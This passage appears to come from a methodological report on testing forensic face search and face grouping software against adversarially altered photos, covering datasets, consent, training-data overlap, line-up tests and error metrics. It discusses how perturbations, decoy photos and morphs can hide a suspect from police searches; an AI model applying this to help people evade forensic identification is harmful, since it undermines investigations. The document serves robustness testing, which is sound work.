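*We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*, a March 2026 post on Magnet's blog, addresses errors in general. In it, Epstein argues that focusing on AI error rates ignores the errors that investigations have always contained. His point about human error is fair, since people did worse than the face models on unedited pairs in Shapira and colleagues' study. It would be unreasonable to reject face search because it makes mistakes if examiners working without it would miss more.

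But that argument requires error rates for both the software and the people, so it is a reason to measure them. Software errors can also be easier to exploit than human errors. If an altered photo gets past one copy of a product, it will probably get past every copy with the same version and settings, in every lab that uses the same probe. Two examiners looking through the same photos are less likely to make the same mistake.

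## Choosing the test images

Sanna and colleagues considered using Celeb-DF, a ready-made collection of 590 real YouTube videos of actors and 5,639 deepfakes made from them. They wanted to type in a person's name and see whether the software found that person, but Celeb-DF identifies people only by number, and its creators didn't publish a list linking the numbers to names. Rather than work out the names by hand, Sanna and colleagues collected their own images.

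Numbered labels would have been enough to test a search that starts from a marked face, because the tester only needs to know which photos show the same person, not who that person is.

### What the images must provide

The tester must be certain of those labels, because a wrong one makes a correct result look like an error. The tester also needs several photos of each person from different occasions, one to search with and the rest to find. Searching with the clean copy of an altered photo would make the match too easy, since both images have the same pose, lighting and expression.

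The test photos should be about as difficult as those on a seized phone. *Facial Identification for Digital Forensic* (Al-Kawaz, 2019) lists low resolution, turned heads, poor light, varied expressions and accessories as typical problems. Al-Kawaz tested three commercial face recognition systems on photos meant to reflect such conditions, and the best identified 67% correctly. The test photos should also be whole images instead of cropped faces, because the software's own cropping can weaken an attack.

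The people should be absent from the product's training data, since most suspects probably are too. This is the hardest requirement to check.

The tester also needs a lawful basis for using the photos. Photos from closed cases would be realistic, but the police obtained them to investigate a crime, and the people in them never agreed to a software test. EU law allows the use of face data to identify someone only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. A consent form for the test should state that the tester will alter the photos and may show them to the vendor.

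### Why celebrities are poor test subjects

Researchers often test with celebrities because the web has many photos of them labelled with names, and developers train their models on celebrities for the same reason. Wu, Tian and colleagues compared the test set LFW with MS1MV2, a common training set, in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024). They used a face model to find the two most similar training images for each test image, and people then checked all 24,000 pairs. The training set included 2,009 people from LFW, or 47% (apparently of the people in LFW's standard test pairs, since LFW as a whole has 5,749). It also contained duplicates or near-duplicates of 384 LFW images.

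Wu and colleagues then trained six kinds of model with and without the shared people. Including these people raised average accuracy on LFW and two harder versions of it by only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, so the overlap seems almost harmless.

In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect at strict similarity thresholds. They trained a model on WebFace42M, which contains about 42 million photos of two million people, and tested it on people from MS1MV3, a dataset related to MS1MV2. Without changing the model, they then removed duplicates and people who seemed to be in the training data from the test set, which left about 10,100 of 93,000 people.

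| Allowed rate of false matches | Missed matches, all test people | Missed matches, remaining people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, even if they look alike. When the test uses those same people, few pairs of different people have a high similarity, so a low threshold keeps false matches rare. The model confuses more pairs among people it wasn't trained on. For them, the threshold at the strictest setting had to rise from 0.34 to 0.53, and many true matches fell below it.

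Random subsets of the same size had almost the same miss rate as the full set, so the smaller number of people doesn't explain the increase. But the remaining people may have had worse photos or more wrong labels, which could be why the search didn't find them in the training data. Another model, trained on a smaller part of WebFace, showed a 6.6-fold increase at the strictest setting instead of 13.9-fold. That fits the overlap explanation, but poor photos could still account for some of the increase.

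Overlap might also make a product look too robust against altered photos. If the model was trained on photos of a person, that person's clean photos may score far above the threshold, so an attacker has to lower the score further. This is only an inference, because Dai and colleagues didn't test attacks.

A tester can't repeat Dai and colleagues' overlap check on a closed product without knowing which photos the vendor trained it on, so the best available clue to overlap is where the test photos came from. Their check covered five sets of photos made for research on masked faces. In the two sets that took celebrity photos from the web, 49% and 60% of the people appeared to be in WebFace42M. In the three sets whose photos were taken by the researchers who made them, the share was at most 0.3%. Volunteers who aren't well known are therefore a much safer choice, although a vendor could have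 trained on photos that aren't in WebFace42M.

A search by name requires the opposite kind of test subject, because the software can only find people whose names it has learned. Excire doesn't publish a list of these names. Sanna and colleagues searched for 25 people who had undergone gender-affirming surgery by typing in their names, and the software found none of them. The researchers suspected that these people weren't in the training data, so they marked the people's faces instead.

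One solution is to search for each name among unaltered photos first and keep only the people the software finds. If it then misses an altered photo of one of them, the tester knows that an unfamiliar name isn't the reason. The results would apply only to famous people, so the tester should report them separately from face search results.

### The available sets

| Set | Size | Main problem for this test | Access |
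|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 13,233 photos of 5,749 people | 4,069 people have only one photo, and many people are in training sets | Free download |
| YouTube Faces | 3,425 videos of 1,595 people | Its names come from LFW, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical | Distributed for research |
| CelebA-HQ | 30,000 portraits | Celebrities, with faces already aligned | Non-commercial research |
| Celeb-DF | 590 real videos and 5,639 deepfakes | Actors, with no names | On request, for research |
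| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million photos of 100,000 people | No consent, and many wrong labels | Microsoft withdrew it in 2019 |
| MegaFace | More than a million photos from Flickr | No consent to face recognition | The University of Washington withdrew it in 2020 |
| DigiFace-1M | 99,999 computer-generated people with five images each, in its larger part | The images aren't real photos | Non-commercial research |
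| FHIBE | 10,318 photos of 1,981 adults | At most ten photos of each person | Free, for evaluation only |

The restriction to non-commercial research might exclude a vendor testing its own product. A police lab should also ask whether it qualifies.

LFW is useful mainly for comparison with older studies. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) created it to help researchers improve face verification. On the set's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, they warn that it isn't suitable for thoroughly vetting commercial software. It contains few badly lit or partly covered faces. It also includes only faces that an older face detector found, so it leaves out many of the faces that software is most likely to miss.

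A withdrawn image set can stay in use through sets derived from it. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned versions of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, and researchers used MS1MV2 to create a larger training set called Glint360K. Dai and colleagues were still using MS1MV3 in 2026. A tester should avoid the withdrawn photos but assume that commercial models may have been trained on images of the people in them.

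Some sets consist of web links instead of image files. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that only 2.2 million of the 2.6 million images in the VGG-Face set were still available at the listed links. Some of the downloaded files were placeholders for deleted photos. Two labs that download such a set a year apart may therefore test on different images.

FHIBE comes closest to meeting the requirements. Sony AI paid people to submit photos of themselves, and according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, every participant gave consent that they can later withdraw. If someone withdraws consent, a tester may need to delete that person's photos and recalculate the results, which is easier if the results for each person are recorded separately.

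*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists face verification among the intended uses of the FHIBE photos, which come from many kinds of cameras and show people in everyday settings. Hutiri and Hoag advise leaving out photos of two people when testing face verification, because someone can have one ID number as the main subject of a photo and a different one as the second person in another. If those photos are included, a correct match could be counted as false.

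FHIBE's photos are PNG files, while phones usually save JPEG or similar compressed formats. A tester could convert the photos to one of those formats, as long as the clean and altered copies go through the same conversion.

The terms of use also limit how a tester can make altered images. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* states that users may not train AI on the photos or try to find out who the people are. An attack that only follows the gradient of an existing model doesn't train anything. But Adv-TGD, the impersonation method described earlier, trains a small add-on to an image generator for every pair of people, which could break the ban on training.

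### Whether synthetic faces can replace real ones

A tester can generate thousands of synthetic faces with known identities, without the risk that a subject will withdraw consent. Newly generated faces also can't have been in the product's training data. However, results on synthetic faces don't reliably predict results on real ones.

In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) created 200,000 images of 8,000 synthetic people and tested two open face models on them. FaceNet was about equally accurate on synthetic and real faces (75.5% and 73.1%), but ArcFace was much more accurate on synthetic faces (95.6%) than on real ones (82.7%).

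Dai and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. With one false match allowed per 10,000 comparisons, their model missed 11.45% of true matches on DigiFace-1M, compared with 1.65% on the real people left after the overlap check. Testing only on synthetic faces would also have made two models look almost equally good. With one false match allowed per million comparisons, they missed about 34% and 35% of true matches on DigiFace-1M, but 19% and 29% on the real faces.

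Norman and colleagues suggest adjusting the blur, noise and compression of synthetic images until a model makes as many errors on them as on real photos. This worked for the open models, but a closed product could need a different adjustment. The method also matches only ordinary errors, so adversarial changes could still affect the product differently on synthetic images than on real photos. Synthetic faces are more useful for adding strangers to a large gallery than for representing the suspects.

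### Relatives, lookalikes and old photos

Most pairs of strangers look so different that almost any model can tell them apart. The photos on a phone are harder to sort, because they often include the owner's brothers, sisters and children. A test without relatives would probably underestimate how often the software links the wrong people.

Public image sets are of little help for testing the classifier on relatives. LFW includes one known pair of twins, but each twin has only one photo and the standard test never compares them. Sony AI knows which FHIBE participants are related but releases only totals, so a tester can't pick out the pairs. Asking volunteers to bring a brother or sister is more practical.

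Unrelated lookalikes are easier to find. Fine-grained LFW, a variant of LFW, replaces the random pairs of strangers with 3,000 similar-looking pairs that people selected. Other variants keep the same people but make the true matches harder. Wu and colleagues' ArcFace model was correct on 99.8% of ordinary LFW pairs, 96.1% of pairs with a large age difference and 93.4% of pairs with different head positions. These sets have the same overlap with training data as LFW, so they are better for finding which comparisons are difficult than for estimating how often a product will fail.

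Surgery is harder to test because time also passes between the photos. Sanna and colleagues collected one photo from before surgery and one from after for each of 25 people who had cosmetic surgery and 25 who had gender-affirming surgery. If the software misses a match, the cause could be the surgery, ageing or different lighting. Two photos from before surgery and two from after would help separate these explanations. If the software matches each pair but doesn't connect the earlier photos with the later ones, photo quality probably isn't the cause. To account for ageing, the tester could add people of similar age who had no surgery and whose photos were taken equally far apart.

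### Using line-ups to control the comparison

The choice of strangers in a gallery can change a result as much as the choice of suspects. Norman and colleagues controlled the choice of strangers with a method based on police line-ups. For each probe, they assembled a different photo of the same person and photos of five decoys, the other people in the collection whose embeddings were most similar to that person's. The software succeeded if it gave the right person a higher similarity score than all five decoys. Guessing would succeed one time in six, or 16.7%.

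The intended line-up contains standard front-facing photos with even lighting, like police mugshots, while the probe can be a casual or poor-quality image. Forensic examiners often do the reverse when searching for a known suspect, starting with a good photo and searching among casual ones.

FaceNet's 73.1% and ArcFace's 82.7% on real faces come from this test. Researchers had previously reported 95% to 99% accuracy for the same models. Norman and colleagues think the task is harder because the line-up contains only one other photo of the person, whereas a full collection may contain several that the software could match. The decoys probably matter more, because they were the five most similar people out of more than 10,000. A face that matched better than all five would usually have matched better than everyone else in the collection too.

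The similarity of the decoys had a large effect on accuracy. With synthetic faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the researchers replaced the closest decoys with less similar people, so a vendor could advertise either figure as the model's accuracy.

The researchers also changed the probe images by adding dark glasses or masks, turning the heads and lowering the light. Together, these changes reduced ArcFace's accuracy on synthetic faces from 95.6% to 88.4%. FaceNet's accuracy with the same changes was 63.1%.

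The method has weaknesses. Norman and colleagues used each model to choose its own decoys, so the line-ups differed between FaceNet and ArcFace. The real photos came from CASIA-WebFace, which developers have used to train both kinds of model, so the results could be higher than they would be for people who aren't in the training data. The test also can't measure how often the software would match an innocent person when the suspect is absent, because every line-up included the right person.

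A tester could adapt the method to altered photos by running each line-up twice, once with the suspect's clean photo and once with its altered copy. If the clean photo ranks first but the altered one falls below a decoy, the alteration caused the drop. The decoys are the same in both runs, so a difference in gallery difficulty can't explain the result. A third run without the suspect would show whether the software still reports one of the decoys as a match. With a closed product, the tester would have to choose the decoys using open models and human judgement.

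### Duplicates, wrong labels and balance

Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. Ten photos from one burst are almost the same photo, so finding all ten is little more evidence of accuracy than finding one. Duplicates labeled with different names do more damage, because the software correctly gives them a very high score and the tester wrongly counts a false match.

Even a few images that appear under two labels can largely determine the result of a test with a strict threshold. Dai and colleagues found such duplicates in MS1MV3. When they allowed one false match per ten million comparisons, the duplicates forced the threshold so high that the model missed 72% of true matches. After they removed the duplicates, it missed 3.6%.

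In *Double Trouble?*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) offer a practical way to find duplicates. They compared file hashes, short codes that are the same for identical files, and then image hashes, which stay similar after small edits. They used a face model to remove pairs that clearly showed different people. From each remaining group, they kept the image with the highest quality score. This removed nine images from LFW and more than 531,000 from a supposedly cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. A tester should remove duplicates before making altered copies, since those copies are meant to be near-duplicates of the clean images.

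Label errors matter most when the software makes few mistakes. The LFW home page lists seven pairs in the standard test that are labeled as the same person but show two different people, although it gives the total as six. A model with 99.8% accuracy gets about 12 of the 6,000 pairs wrong, so more than half of its apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels. If the test photos are of volunteers, the tester can ask each person to confirm their own.

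The set also needs a balance of ages, sexes and ancestries among both the people searched for and the strangers. If a tester searched for an elderly woman in a gallery of young men, almost any product would avoid false matches. LFW has relatively few women and very few people over 80. Sony AI aimed for an even spread across 50 groups in FHIBE, but the final set has too many young adults and too few older ones. Norman and colleagues' test by ancestry included 1,659 synthetic white people and only 208 black people, so the figure for black people is less certain.

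### What remains unknown about children

Investigators use image tools in child abuse cases, where they may need to find every photo of a particular victim. Possessing or sharing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions for the police and a few authorised organisations. Sharing them would also harm the victims again. Sanna and colleagues found a published description of a research collection developed with the Brazilian police, but the images weren't public.

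LFW has very few children and no babies, and FHIBE includes only adults. Testers therefore can't use these sets to measure how often a product confuses two children, or to check whether it connects photos of the same child taken several years apart. It is also unclear whether an alteration that works on adult faces works equally well on children's.

A police unit with lawful access could run the test on its own computers and publish only the error counts. Other researchers could then check the procedure but not the images. Researchers could answer some of the questions about age without any illegal material by using ordinary family photos, with the parents' permission and, where possible, the child's agreement.

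Anyone collecting test photos from the public should also screen them for known abuse images. Before releasing FHIBE, Sony AI compared its images with a database of hashes of such images from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US.

### A worked specification

The plan below is for a test of dodging. The numbers are a reasonable starting point, but the final size of the image set depends on how small a difference the test needs to detect.

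| Part of the test | People | Photos of each | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of the people searched for | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Gallery photos of the same people | the same 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Brothers or sisters of 50 of them | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Unrelated people | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Images without faces | none | none | 5,000 |

The 200 people and the 50 relatives should be newly recruited volunteers who aren't well known. Each person should have one probe that resembles an identity photo and one that resembles a casual photo. The ten gallery photos should come from different days and include some small, badly lit or partly covered faces. Where possible, two of these photos should have been taken at least ten years before the rest. FHIBE could probably supply the unrelated people, although a few of them may be related to each other without the tester knowing.

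The images without faces should include documents, screenshots, landscapes and objects that a detector might mistake for a face, such as the car wheel that FDRI detected as one. They show how often the software detects a face where there is none, and they make the collection more like the images on a real phone.

The tester then makes two more versions of each of the 2,000 gallery photos, one with the adversarial change and one with random noise at the same perturbation budget. All three versions need the same file format and compression. The tester builds three collections of 12,500 images, which differ only in the version of those 2,000 photos. The probes stay clean in all three. The versions are kept in separate collections because the software could otherwise use a clean photo to group its altered copy with the person's other photos. Each additional attack needs another 2,000 altered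 photos and another collection.

Before anyone tries the software, a person outside the test team should set aside 30% of each group for the final test. That comes to 60 of the people searched for, 15 of the relatives, 300 unrelated people and 1,500 images without faces. The split must be by person, so that no one appears on both sides, and must keep relatives together. The team can use the other 70% to choose settings and improve the attacks. It should receive the final test images only after it has fixed the product version, the threshold and the method of altering images, and should use them once. Because FHIBE is public, a vendor could already have seen the photos of unrelated people, but it would not have had access to the volunteers' photos.

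## Measuring errors in searches and groups

Suppose a tester alters 100 photos and compares the software's result on each one with its result on the clean copy. The software misses 50 of the altered photos and 20 of the clean copies. Reporting an attack success rate of 50% could be misleading, because some of those 50 misses may have nothing to do with the attack.

| | Altered copy matched | Altered copy missed | Total |
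|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy matched | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Clean copy missed | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The alteration hid 32 of the 80 photos that the software would otherwise have found, or 40%. (Two photos matched only after the alteration, which can happen when a score is close to the threshold.) The miss rate rose by 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. All three figures are correct, but 40% is the best measure of the attack itself:

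attack success rate = photos matched when clean but missed when altered ÷ photos matched when clean.

The choice matters most for weak attacks. An alteration that did nothing would score 20% if the tester divided by all 100 photos, and 0% with this formula.

In RobFR, Yang and colleagues calculate the attack success rate over all pairs, including those the model already got wrong. This hardly affects the results for their ordinary models, which were wrong on less than 2% of clean pairs. The adversarially trained models were wrong on 9% to 15%, so an alteration with no effect would appear to succeed about that often. The median smallest change they report is also affected, because they count a pair that is already wrong as needing no change. If 15% of pairs count as zero, the reported median is the 41st percentile of the pairs the model got right. RobFR may therefore slightly understate how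 much adversarial training helped.

The recommended formula has a drawback too, because a product could have a low attack success rate as a result of performing poorly on clean photos. If it misses most of them, only the photos that are easiest to find remain in the denominator, and those are the hardest to hide. Testers should always report the clean miss rate alongside the attack success rate, and compare two products on the photos that both found when clean.

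The denominator of an impersonation success rate is the number of photos whose clean copies did not already match the target. Adv-TGD's average success rate was 85.9%, but 4.3% of the photos matched before the attack. Excluding those photos would lower the rate only to about 85%, assuming they still matched afterwards. The same exclusion would lower a weak attack's success rate from 10% to about 6%.

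The choice of probe also affects how many altered photos escape a search. The test plan above compares two probes with ten gallery photos for each of 200 people, which makes 4,000 comparisons. An altered photo may escape a search with the identity photo but not one with the casual photo. The tester should report the success rate for each type of probe and the share of photos hidden from both, since a careful examiner would try more than one probe.

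### Errors in a search

NIST uses two error rates to test face search, which *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes as FNIR(N, R, T) and FPIR(N, T). N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of candidates the examiner looks at, and T is the similarity threshold.

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person among the first R candidates with a score of at least T. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone with a score of at least T.

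*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about NIST's tests, distinguishes two ways of searching. In an investigation, the software returns a ranked list for a human to review, whatever the scores, which amounts to setting T to zero. In "lights out" identification, the software acts on the result without human review, so T has to be high enough to keep false positives rare.

For an investigation, the useful figure is the chance that the right person appears in the first k results:

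hit rate at rank k = 1 − FNIR(N, k, 0).

FPIR depends heavily on the size of the gallery. If the software falsely matches two strangers with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p, the false match rate per comparison, is one in a million, about 2% of searches on a phone with 20,000 strangers' faces would return at least one false match. In a gallery of 12 million, almost every search would. A vendor's false match rate therefore means little without the number of faces in the gallery.

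For a seized phone, these measures should count missed photos instead of failed searches, because the examiner wants every photo of the suspect. A search that finds only one of the suspect's ten photos would not count as a failed search, even though it misses 90% of them. The number of missed photos also depends on how many results the examiner looks at. If a phone holds 300 photos of the suspect and the examiner looks at only the first 100 results, at least two thirds of the photos will go unseen even with perfect software.

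Raw scores from different products are not comparable. Grother shows results for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and another scored it 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 algorithm scored it 2,521, a failed match. To compare products fairly, a tester has to set their thresholds so that they all produce the same rate of false matches.

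### A forensic test with lists of 100 candidates

Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluation of the Recognition Accuracy of Commercial Off-the-shelf Face Identification Systems* (2020) is the closest thing to a large accuracy test of forensic face search. It covers four commercial systems, each of which returned 100 candidates for an expert to check. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office supplied the photos. The gallery held about 4.8 million frontal portraits of three million people.

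The table shows how often the best system in each category left the right person out of its 100 results. Each row covers 10,000 searches.

| Probe photo | Missed by the best system |
|---|---|
| Frontal portrait | 0.3% |
| Frontal portrait of a person with a beard | 0.4% |
| Half-profile, with the head turned 45° | 3.0% |

Glasses made no significant difference. Gaps of up to about nine years since the gallery photo made no significant difference either, although that test used only 600 photos of 147 people. With good photos, the systems also tolerated heads turned by up to 30° or tilted up or down by up to 20°.

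Fraunhofer IGD then damaged copies of the frontal probes in various ways. The best systems showed no significant rise in misses as long as the peak signal-to-noise ratio stayed at 20 decibels or more. A ratio of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 25 colour levels. In RobFR, changes of one or two levels fooled open models because the attacker chose their direction. Tolerance of ordinary damage is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness, even when the damage is much larger than the attack.

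Merging the candidate lists of two systems roughly halved the misses. The method, a Borda count, gives each candidate points for their place in each list and ranks candidates by their total. It might also reduce misses on altered photos if the alteration worked against only one of the systems, but Fraunhofer IGD did not test this.

The test gallery contained standard portraits, an important difference from a phone's gallery, which is full of casual photos. The results also apply only to the systems as Fraunhofer IGD configured them.

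### What the latest NIST results show

NIST's 2026 results show that the best algorithms are now very accurate on clean photos. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that an algorithm from Idemia, a French biometrics company, missed 1.11% of people in a gallery of 12 million when the FPIR was 0.1%. The article also gives a miss rate of 0.05% for the same kind of photo and gallery size, but doesn't state the threshold. The first rate is about 22 times the second, probably because the second comes from a more lenient setting or from counting the top result whatever its score.

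Photo quality matters even more. Idemia's algorithm missed 0.55% of people in webcam photos, 4.74% in photos from airport kiosks and 7.50% in profile photos. It ranked first for webcam photos but 26th for profile photos.

A larger gallery also increases misses, because the threshold has to rise to keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) the same. Biometric Update's *Youverse highlights population-scale facial recognition accuracy in NIST evaluation* describes an algorithm that missed 0.43% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million, at an FPIR of about 0.3%. In a gallery of 12 million, it missed 1.03%, apparently at the same FPIR.

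A phone holds far fewer faces than these galleries, which makes the search easier, but its photos are usually worse. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother also lists "the image is not manipulated" among the conditions for a successful search.

Rankings can also change quickly. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) describes the rapid rise of TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known newcomer, in the September results. NIST then paused the test and scheduled it to restart on 30 November with new datasets and rules, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters*. New entrants must also meet a minimum standard in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new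 accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Error rates from before and after these changes may not be comparable.

### How a single figure can hide a failure

Overall accuracy is almost useless for a phone search. If ten of 20,000 faces belong to the suspect, software that returns no matches still classifies 99.95% of them correctly.

The area under a curve is a more sophisticated summary, but it can hide the same failure. The curve plots the share of true matches found against the share of strangers falsely matched, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random true match scores higher than a random stranger.

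Suppose the suspect's clean photos score between 0.75 and 0.90, no stranger scores above 0.30, and the threshold is 0.70. An attack lowers the suspect's photos to between 0.45 and 0.60. The area stays at its maximum of 1 because these photos still score higher than every stranger, but the software now misses all of the suspect's photos because they fall below the threshold.

The attack succeeds completely against a lab that relies on the threshold, but an examiner who ignored the threshold and read down a ranked list would still find every photo. A tester therefore has to measure the product the way the lab uses it, or report results for both uses.

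Misses can rise abruptly at a strict threshold, as in these NIST figures for one iris recognition algorithm searching a gallery of 500,000 people.

| Measure | Two eyes | One eye |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 0.37% | 0.83% |
| Missed with FPIR at 1% | 0.51% | 1.2% |
| Missed with FPIR at 0.1% | 0.61% | 11.3% |

With one eye, the algorithm looks only slightly worse until the last row, where it misses more than a tenth of people at the strict setting. A buyer who compared only the first two rows would not expect so many misses.

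A threshold that suits good photos may also fail on poor ones. In one of Grother's examples, a face image of only 32 × 24 pixels received a high score against a different person. He also shows that both error rates rise as the head turns. Small and angled faces are common on phones, so a tester should report errors separately for them.

### The examiner's workload

Lowering the threshold finds more altered photos but gives the examiner more faces to review. NIST plots this trade-off for fingerprint searches, with the average length of the candidate list at each threshold. The same plot would be useful for face searches, because two products with equal miss rates may produce lists of very different lengths.

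The examiner's workload can also be a measure of robustness. Suppose the suspect's ten clean photos all appear in the first 12 results, but after an attack the last of them is in 640th place. At two seconds a face, finding all ten now takes about 21 minutes instead of 24 seconds, which is inconvenient but feasible. If the last one had fallen to 15,000th place, the examiner would need more than eight hours and would probably never see it. A miss rate at one threshold would be the same in both cases.

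Attackers can push a photo down the list without altering it. In FoggySight (Evtimov, 2021), volunteers upload decoy photos to protect someone else from face searches. If decoys on a phone filled the first 100 places, the hit rate at rank 100 would be zero even though the suspect's own photos scored as highly as before.

Examiners can also make mistakes. NIST's one-to-many test doesn't measure examiners' accuracy, so its miss rates cover only the software's misses. In Shapira and colleagues' study, people judged about 85% of unedited pairs correctly. If examiners did no better and the software returned 95% of the suspect's photos, the two together would find about 81% of them.

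### Errors in groups

Automatic grouping has no probe and no ranked list, so it needs different measures. Pairwise precision and recall treat every pair of images as a separate decision:

pairwise precision = same-person pairs placed together ÷ all pairs placed together

pairwise recall = same-person pairs placed together ÷ all same-person pairs.

Low precision means that the software has mixed different people, and low recall means that it has split up photos of one person.

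BCubed precision and recall are calculated for each image, then averaged over all images. An image's precision is the share of its group, including itself, that shows the same person. Its recall is the share of all images of that person that are in its group.

If two people, A and B, have ten images each and the software groups them perfectly, all four measures are 1. If someone then alters one of A's images to resemble both people, the software may merge the two groups. The merged group has 20 images, which make 190 pairs. Only 90 of these pairs show the same person, 45 for A and 45 for B, so pairwise precision is 90/190, or 0.47. For each image, ten of the 20 images in the group show the same person, counting the image itself, so BCubed precision is 0.50. Both recall measures remain 1 because each person's images are still together.

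In the other main case, the altered image ends up in a group of its own. A's remaining nine images make 36 pairs and B's ten make 45, so pairwise recall is 81/90, or 0.90. For BCubed recall, A's nine remaining images each have a recall of 0.9, the altered one has 0.1, and B's ten each have 1. The average is 18.2/20, or 0.91. Precision remains 1.

The table adds two more outcomes, calculated the same way.

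| What happens to A's images | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | BCubed precision | BCubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merges A's group with B's | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One drops out | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One moves to B's group | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All ten scatter into groups of one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

One altered image can do far more damage by causing separate groups to merge than by dropping out of its own group. Software that groups faces by single links, as described earlier, is vulnerable to such merges, while software that requires most of the faces in two groups to match is less so. To confirm that the altered image caused a merge, a tester can replace it with its clean copy and group the collection again.

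A morph could cause a merger because it blends two faces into one image that resembles both people. According to Grother, detectors that examine a morph on its own can work well on the morphing methods they were trained on, but don't generalise to others.

Researchers have published few attacks on face grouping. *Ulixes* (2022) adds faint noise to a person's photos so that their embeddings don't form an identifiable group. This attack is closest to the last row of the table. *Ulixes* reports that several clustering methods could not reliably label the altered photos. Neither *Ulixes* nor the attack on Face++ described earlier involved a forensic product, and no published test seems to measure how often one altered photo merges two particular people's groups.

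Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F-score, 2PR/(P + R). *CLIP-Cluster* (Shen, 2023) reports a score of 94.22 out of 100 on part of MS1M, a set of celebrity photos. The dropout example above would score 94.7 by the pairwise measure even though the attack succeeded, so a high F-score doesn't rule out a successful attack on one photo. The merger example would score 64.

The problem gets worse in a large collection. With 1,000 people and ten photos each, one dropout lowers pairwise recall only to 0.9998, and one merger lowers pairwise precision only to 0.998. Testers should therefore calculate results separately for each person whose photos were attacked.

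Pairwise measures also give large groups too much weight. Imagine a phone with 2,000 photos of its owner and ten photos each of 100 other people. If the software groups the owner's photos perfectly but puts every other photo in its own group, pairwise recall is still 0.998. BCubed recall is 0.70, which better reflects that the grouping failed for 100 of the 101 people.

Precision alone can also be misleading. Software that put every image in its own group would have a BCubed precision of 1, because no group would contain images of different people. Images in which the software finds no face should count as groups of one, so that they lower recall.

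### Success at different budgets

An attack success rate applies to one perturbation budget. A tester can learn more by finding the smallest successful change for each photo and plotting the share of photos that the attack hides at each budget. Yang and colleagues find the smallest change by raising the budget until the attack works, then repeatedly halving the gap between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked.

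The median smallest change is the budget at which this curve reaches 50%. Two products with the same median can behave very differently, as in these invented figures.

| Budget, in colour levels | Product X, photos hidden | Product Y, photos hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 95% | 60% |
| 16 | 100% | 70% |

Both products have a median of 4, but Product Y is worse against an attacker who wants the change to be invisible, and Product X against one who will accept visible noise.

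The curve can also reveal a faulty test. An attacker with no limit on the change could paint the face plain grey, so the success rate should reach 100% as the budget grows. If Y's curve stayed at 70% however large the budget became, something other than the product's robustness would be making the attack fail.

The smallest change a tester finds is only an upper limit on the change needed, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. On all 15 ordinary models in RobFR, a slower attack that searched directly for small changes found smaller ones than the iterative method. For ResNet50, the median root-mean-square change needed for dodging fell from 0.86 levels to 0.79.

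Finding the smallest change is impractical with most closed products, because every new budget needs its own collection of images. Testing a few fixed budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, would give a rough curve with four collections. When the attacker has only a surrogate model, a photo may be hidden from the search at 4 levels but found again at 8. The tester can still count it as hidden at 8, because an attacker with the larger budget could choose the smaller change.

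### Measuring how visible a change is

An attack's high success rate means little if the alteration ruins the photo. The usual measures of visible change can give conflicting results, and no automatic measure reliably replaces a human viewer.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) | The biggest change to any one colour value | Ignores where the changes are and how many there are |
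| Root-mean-square change | The typical change over all colour values | Can be low for a small but obvious mark |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Similarity of brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas | An unchanged background raises the average |
| Learned similarity, such as LPIPS | Similarity of the features a trained network extracts from each image | An adversarial change can fool that network too |
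| Human judgement | Whether people notice the change or recognise the person | Slow, and sensitive to the question |

The largest change and the root-mean-square change can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. Changing every colour value by 8 levels gives 8 on both measures. Changing one value in a thousand by 80 levels, which might look like a new mole, gives a largest change of 80 but a root-mean-square change of only 2.5.

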